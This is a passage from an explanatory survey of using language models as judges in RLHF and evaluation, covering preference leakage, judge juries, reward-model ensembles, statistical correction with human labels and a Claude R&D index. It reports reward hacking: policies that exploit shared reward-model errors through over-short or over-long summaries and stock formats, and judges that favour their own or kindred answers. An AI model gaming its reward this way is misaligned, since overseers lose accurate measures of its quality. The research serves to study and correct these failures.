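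Leakage seems to involve taste more than shared factual mistakes. It was lowest on mathematics and higher on subjective tasks such as writing. In a later test, rewriting the responses to remove their style lowered the leakage score for students of GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could barely recognise their own students' writing, but a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students wrote a response was right 82.4% of the time. As with self-preference, familiarity may therefore matter more than recognising the author.

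### Juries of smaller models

Several judges might correct one another's errors. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a jury of three small models from different families, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 alone. For factual questions, the judges decided whether a response matched a reference answer. The team measured how well their verdicts agreed with people's using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

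| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single jury member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Jury of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The jury beat GPT-4 on all three tests at less than a seventh of the cost. The gap between its accuracy estimates and people's also varied less from model to model than any single judge's did. However, the jury was barely better than its best member, and on HotpotQA it was slightly worse. Part of GPT-4's weakness came from its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

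The reference answers also made shared errors less likely. A judge that is given the correct date doesn't have to recall it, so these tests are weak evidence of how juries perform without reference answers. Verga and colleagues ran one test without them, in which they ranked chatbots with the jury and with each judge, then compared the rankings with people's votes on Chatbot Arena. The jury's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with people's, compared with 0.88 for the best single jury member and 0.82 for GPT-4.

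### The effective number of judges

How much a jury can help depends on the correlation between its members' errors. Suppose n judges make errors with the same variance v, and every pair has an error correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, while for m independent judges it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

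Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7. Adding judges can never raise the number above 1/ρ.

| Judges | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula from survey statistics to nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The label that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

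On RewardBench, the same panel counted as 2.0 judges. Its majority vote was 92.7% accurate, while the best single judge reached 95.5%. Identifying that judge requires correct labels, so a panel can still be a sensible choice without them. On the sentence task, asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Using judges from different families made little difference. Pairs from the same family had a correlation only 0.05 higher than pairs from different families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.9.

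Some of the correlation comes from the questions rather than the models. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100 human labels. Although the draws were independent, each panel's effective number of judges was only four to six, because ambiguous items led many simulated people to disagree with the majority label. The models' effective number was still only about half that.

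A panel of 32 judges did no better on the same kind of task, counting as 2.0 to 2.2 by the same formula (Li, Yu and Li, 2026, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*). In the paper's smaller panels, made up of the five or seven most accurate judges, replacing one or two with less accurate judges that made different mistakes raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Comparing judges' mistakes on a labelled sample may therefore be a better way to choose a panel than picking the top scorers or one model from each company.

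The effective number also leaves out any bias that is the same on every item, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation between the judges' errors.

### Reward models with separate pretraining

Researchers can combine reward models in the same way, to make it harder for a policy to exploit any one model's errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how different the combined models need to be. The Google team pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, using a different seed each time, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

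The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary validation data but differed more on the responses that best-of-N selected. When one reward model gave a response its top score, reward models built from the same pretrained model scored that response higher than reward models built from a different one. At every model size, two reward models with different pretraining gave their top scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further, especially with a weak KL penalty.

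Bai and colleagues' split-data test for over-optimisation used two reward models that shared pretraining. Given this result, Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the test may have understated how much the policy was exploiting its reward.

The team then trained policies on the combined scores of five reward models, using the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the reward when the models disagree. Groups of reward models that were pretrained separately produced better policies than groups whose models differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model.

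Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models didn't eliminate reward hacking. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats. In each case, all the ensemble members made similar errors, so disagreement between them didn't lower the reward. These errors probably came from the preference data, which every member was trained on, so separate pretraining couldn't correct them.

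### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Judge models may agree because they all recognise quality or because they share a preference that people don't. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two explanations using 1,182 responses in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models rated each response on three criteria. Two were fairly subjective, and the third, task quality, covered requirements that a rater can check. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

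| Criterion | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language use | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Absence of made-up content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the subjective criteria, the models agreed with one another about as much as people did with one another. They agreed with people much less, which measuring only the agreement between models would not have revealed.

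The team also tested whether averaging more judges would help. They compared the judges' scores with the average of two people's scores and converted the correlation r to an angle, arccos |r|. A smaller angle means closer agreement; a correlation of 0.5 gives 60 degrees, and zero gives 90. As a human baseline, they compared the remaining person's scores with the same two-person average.

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (estimate) | One person |
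|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language use | 75.4° | 67.6° | 66.5° | 64.4° |
| Absence of made-up content | 73.1° | 65.5° | 64.6° | 63.8° |
| Task quality | 60.7° | 51.2° | 50.0° | 56.4° |

Two judges were enough to match one person on task quality. On the subjective criteria, even an unlimited number of similar judges would fall slightly short of one person, although averaging their ratings removes random errors that the person's ratings still contain. This estimate is extrapolated from only five judges, and task quality was the only checkable criterion, so the contrast between the two kinds of criterion needs testing elsewhere.

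Mukherjee and colleagues found no sign of family preference on a separate set of health questions. Judges from the Sarvam and Qwen families rated their own family's answers within 0.035 standard deviations of how other judges rated them. The test covers only two families, and the judges agreed only weakly with one another on these questions, which would make a small preference hard to detect. They agreed even less with people. In each of the three most similar pairs of judges, the two came from different companies, so a panel of judges from different developers, none of which favors its own family, could still agree on ratings that people wouldn't give.

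## How many human labels a judge can replace

Comparing judges with one another can't reveal the errors they all make, so some human labels are necessary. Because these are expensive, researchers often have a judge grade thousands of responses and people grade a few hundred. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the small human sample alone gives a high-variance estimate, while the judge's verdicts alone give a biased one. Combining the two removes the bias but often saves fewer human labels than the judge's accuracy would suggest.

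### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose a judge compares a trained policy with its starting model on 5,000 prompts and picks the trained policy 64% of the time. People then label another 200 prompts drawn at random from the same source. On these prompts, people pick the trained policy 55% of the time and the judge picks it 61% of the time. The judge seems to overrate the policy by 6 points, so the corrected win rate is 64 − 6 = 58%.

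Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method. For an average such as a win rate, the estimate is

(mean judge verdict on N unlabelled items) + (mean of human label minus judge verdict on n labelled items).

The second term removes the judge's average bias, whether it comes from length, family preference or something nobody has thought of. Adjusting for one suspected bias is riskier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that adjusting for length made a judge worse at finding the best summaries in a dataset where people also tended to rate longer summaries higher.

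The variance of the estimate is

Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n.

Judge verdicts are cheap, so N can be large enough to make the first part of the variance negligible. Human labels alone would give a variance of Var(human)/n. The correction therefore helps only if the differences between human and judge labels vary less than the human labels do.

The method's confidence intervals are valid however good or bad the judge is, and *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirmed in its own simulations that they contain the true value as often as they should. But the labelled items must be a random sample. If people label only the pairs that look interesting, the judge's bias on those pairs may differ from its bias on the rest. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications to AI evaluation also assume that earlier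 preferences don't influence which items or pairs of models are chosen next.

Another approach is to estimate how often the judge accepts good responses (t) and bad ones (f). If the judge accepts a share J of all responses, the true share of good ones is (J − f)/(t − f). With t = 0.9, f = 0.2 and J = 0.76, that gives 0.8. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses both rates in its estimate. But a researcher can't safely reuse the rates for a new policy, because training may have taught that policy to write bad responses that the judge accepts.

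### A judge that is right 90% of the time

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge marks 10% of its answers wrongly, rejecting correct answers on 5% of questions and accepting wrong ones on another 5%. These errors cancel out, so the judge's average verdict equals the model's true accuracy. But the researcher doesn't know that and still has to estimate the judge's bias.

Each human label is 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The human label minus the judge's label is 1 on 5% of questions, −1 on another 5% and 0 on the rest, with a variance of 0.10. The plain correction is therefore slightly worse than ignoring the judge.

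*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the judge's verdicts a weight, λ. The estimate becomes

(mean human label) + λ × (mean verdict on unlabelled items − mean verdict on labelled items).

If the judge rates the labelled answers lower than the others, people probably labelled a harder sample than average, and the second term raises the estimate. A λ of 1 gives the plain correction, and a λ of 0 leaves the judge out. With many unlabelled items, the best λ is the covariance between the human labels and the judge's verdicts divided by the variance of the verdicts. Here it is 0.04/0.09, or 0.44, which reduces the variance to 0.072. The researcher therefore needs about 20% fewer human labels for the same precision, or 800 instead of 1,000.

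The saving depends heavily on which errors the judge makes. All three judges in this table agree with people on 90% of answers.

| Judge's errors | Accuracy estimate without correction | Variance per label, plain correction | Variance per label, best weight | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers only | 80% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 44% |
| Balanced | 90% | 0.10 | 0.072 | 20% |
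| Accepts every answer | 100% | 0.09 | 0.09 | none |

The judge that accepts everything is useless, yet its agreement rate is as high as the others'. If a paper reports only agreement with people, readers therefore learn little about how many labels the judge could replace. The agreement rate also puts only a loose limit on the judge's bias. With 85% agreement, a judge's average can be up to 15 points too high for one policy and 15 points too low for another, so only a difference of more than 30 points between the two averages would guarantee the correct order.

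### The limit of one half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on this saving. If the judge's rate of agreement with the human labels is at least 0.5 and no higher than the graded model's true score, such as its accuracy, correction can save at most half the human labels, however many judge verdicts the researcher collects.

The proof has two parts. First, with right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased method has a lower variance than the weighted correction. Its variance, with unlimited verdicts, is

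Var(human) × (1 − ρ²) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between human labels and judge verdicts. The share of labels saved is therefore ρ², and the second part shows that ρ² can't exceed one half.

A simplified version of the second part starts with the variance in correctness that remains once the verdict is known. Let p be the share of answers with a given verdict that are actually correct. The remaining variance is p(1 − p), averaged over verdicts. For each verdict, p(1 − p) is at least half the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is the error rate of the best possible guess given that verdict.

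That person's error rate is at least 1 − b, because trusting the judge gives an error rate of 1 − a, which is at least 1 − b, and always guessing "correct" gives exactly 1 − b. The remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − b)/2. Without the judge it was b(1 − b), so at least 1/(2b) of it remains, which is never less than half. For b = 0.9, the saving can be at most 44%, and the judge that rejects only correct answers reaches that limit.

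The maximum saving in human labels is even smaller when the judge shares the graded model's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues show that the saving is at most 11% on two-option questions if the judge fails every question the model fails.

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the graded model can save more labels. If it makes half as many, the maximum saving rises to 75%. Dorner and colleagues also point out that judging may be much easier than answering, as when a judge checks a response against a source. But their experiments suggest that large savings are rare. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, leading models of the time saved more than half the labels only when they judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts saved more labels, but still less than half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

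Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects didn't change the results much, although a judge that is weaker than the graded model overall may be stronger in some subjects. When GPT-4 judged a stronger Claude model, it saved less than half of the human labels in every subject. When the Claude model judged GPT-4, it saved more than half in six subjects.

### Win rates near 50%

The theorem's condition often fails in RLHF evaluations, where b is a win rate rather than an accuracy. If a policy beats its starting model 55% of the time, b is 0.55, and a judge may well agree with people more often than that. The saving can then exceed one half, but the correlation ρ still determines it. When the win rate is 50% and the judge's errors are balanced, ρ is 2a − 1, so the share of labels saved is (2a − 1)².

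| Agreement with people | Human labels saved |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 90% | 64% |

In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with people in 80 to 85% of comparisons. By this formula, that rate of agreement would save between a third and a half of the human labels. In Dorner and colleagues' analysis of data from the same benchmark, GPT-4's verdicts always saved less than half of the labels, though they came close to half for some models.

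Both the theorem and the formula treat the human label as the truth. If contractors are biased, the correction moves the estimate towards their biased average.

### Questions the judge can't answer

A judge's overall agreement rate can hide questions on which its verdicts are almost worthless. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, including one on how a two-year telephone lease would affect a company's accounts. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked 1,200 responses from six models as correct or incorrect, and five of these models then served as judges.

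The judges had also answered the questions, so the team could separate those each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when it had to pick the correct response from a pair.

| Reference answer in the judge's prompt | Questions GPT-4o got right | Questions GPT-4o got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
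| Expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Giving the judge a correct reference answer removed most of the gap. With an expert's answer, even Qwen2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o without one. Giving GPT-4o its own answer as the reference made its judgements worse on questions it had got wrong, perhaps because it marked responses against its own mistake.

The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges had an average kappa of 0.69 when given expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that Krumdick and colleagues had deliberately made wrong. In practice, 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with the MT-Bench questions had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

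Judges also accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. Expert references reduced this difference without eliminating it.

Writing and checking each finance question and its reference answer took about an hour, but the answer can be used to grade every later policy. A human label applies to only one response, so a researcher needs new labels when the policy changes. Writing reference answers is therefore a better use of people's time for questions that have a definite answer. The career prompt has no such answer, so human labels on a sample of responses remain the only direct check.

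### An experiment with an 8-billion-parameter policy

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether labels from a language model can improve an 8-billion-parameter policy's answers to everyday requests. The experiment could use these models and labels:

| Role | Choice |
|---|---|
| Policy | Tulu 3 8B SFT, trained with PPO |
| Reward model | built from the same checkpoint |
| Training judge | a large Qwen model that labels 60,000 pairs |
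| Evaluator | a Gemini model |
| Human sample | 300 comparisons for each checkpoint tested |

The policy has already had supervised fine-tuning, so an improvement is less likely to come from learning the answer format. Malik and colleagues also used this checkpoint for PPO, and their results show what a successful run looks like. By the earlier memory count, PPO with four 8-billion-parameter models needs about 288 gigabytes, which fits on a machine with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

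The lineage effect in those PPO runs is a reason to build the reward model from the policy's own checkpoint. A 70-billion-parameter reward model is worth considering if the goal is mathematics, but Ivison and colleagues found little benefit overall. Before training, the researcher measures the reward variance on the policy's own responses, as Razin and colleagues did.

The Qwen judge can be large because it finishes labelling before PPO begins. It compares each pair in both orders and reasons before choosing, because Lee and colleagues found that reasoning improved agreement with people. The pairs should come from the prompts used in PPO and include the policy's own responses. Malik and colleagues got weaker policies with the Skywork pairs, which did not. The judge should choose between responses but not write them, because preference leakage was much smaller when the judge had only chosen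 between them.

The evaluator must be unrelated to both Llama and Qwen. A Gemini model qualifies if no Gemini model wrote the supervised fine-tuning examples, which the researcher can check because the Tulu data are public. The evaluator compares each pair of responses in both orders, and the researcher reports its win rates with and without an adjustment for length. For prompts with definite answers, the evaluator also receives a verified reference answer. A jury of judges from different companies would be a reasonable alternative, but it couldn't replace the human sample because such judges share many errors.

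The researcher uses the judge to plot the win rate over the starting model during training and to pick the best checkpoint. People then compare the starting model's responses with those of the best and final checkpoints, on prompts not used for training or for picking the checkpoint. Each of the two checkpoints needs its own 300 human labels because the judge's bias can grow as training continues. For each checkpoint, the judge also grades the 300 labelled prompts and 2,000 others.

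With human labels alone, 300 comparisons give a 95% confidence interval of about ±5.7 points. If the judge agrees with people 80% of the time and its errors are balanced, the weighted correction narrows the interval to about ±4.7 points. That is precise enough to detect effects like those in Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment, where people preferred the trained policies 68 to 74% of the time, but not to reliably detect a true win rate of 53%.

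Suppose the judge prefers the best checkpoint on 65% of the 2,000 prompts and on 64% of the labelled ones, but people prefer it on only 52% of the labelled ones. With a weight of 0.5, the corrected estimate is 52 + 0.5 × (65 − 64) = 52.5%. The interval includes 50%, so the experiment hasn't shown an improvement that people would notice, although the judge's results alone would have looked like a clear success.

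The result would be easier to interpret with several random seeds, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, and a control run with shuffled rewards.

### What a paper should report

Another team can interpret or repeat such an experiment only if the paper identifies every model and its relation to the others. A useful report would include:

- the exact checkpoint, size and numerical precision of the policy, reward model, value model and every judge, with access dates for commercial models;
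- the starting model of the reward model, and whether it shares the policy's lineage or only its family;
- which people or models wrote the fine-tuning examples, wrote the responses in the preference pairs and labelled those pairs;
- the training algorithm, KL coefficient, number of responses per prompt and any rescaling of rewards;
- the judges' full prompts, including any reference answers, and the treatment of order and ties;
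- how the researchers picked the final checkpoint, and the results of all random seeds, including failed runs;
- how they sampled the items for human labelling, how often people agreed with one another, and how often the judge agreed with them on the trained policy's responses.

If the researchers also release the human labels and the judge's verdicts, readers can calculate the correlation and the corrected estimate themselves.

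Some papers from 2026 already disclose much of this. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which studies what a judge needs to see to notice errors, names Gemini 2.5 Flash as the feedback judge in its main feedback experiments. It lists the results that come from a single run with one judge family and states that no person audited the scoring. It also identifies the results that don't depend on a language model's matching decisions.

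*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that all its agents and judges came from one proprietary model family, so it can't separate the faults of judges in general from those of that family. Human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality test cases. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so the ground truth for most cases is another model's label. *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes best practices for using language models as judges.

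AI companies face the same issue when they measure their own work. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models carry out. According to the index, Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision as of August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and separate Claude graders assigned the level of automation.

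Separate models investigate and grade the work, but both are Claude models, and the index measures Claude's contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The correction described above would suit the index, which is an average over many rated items. If staff or outside reviewers rated a random sample of 200 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, their labels alone would estimate a share near 26% to within about 6 percentage points, and Claude's ratings of the remaining tasks could narrow that range.
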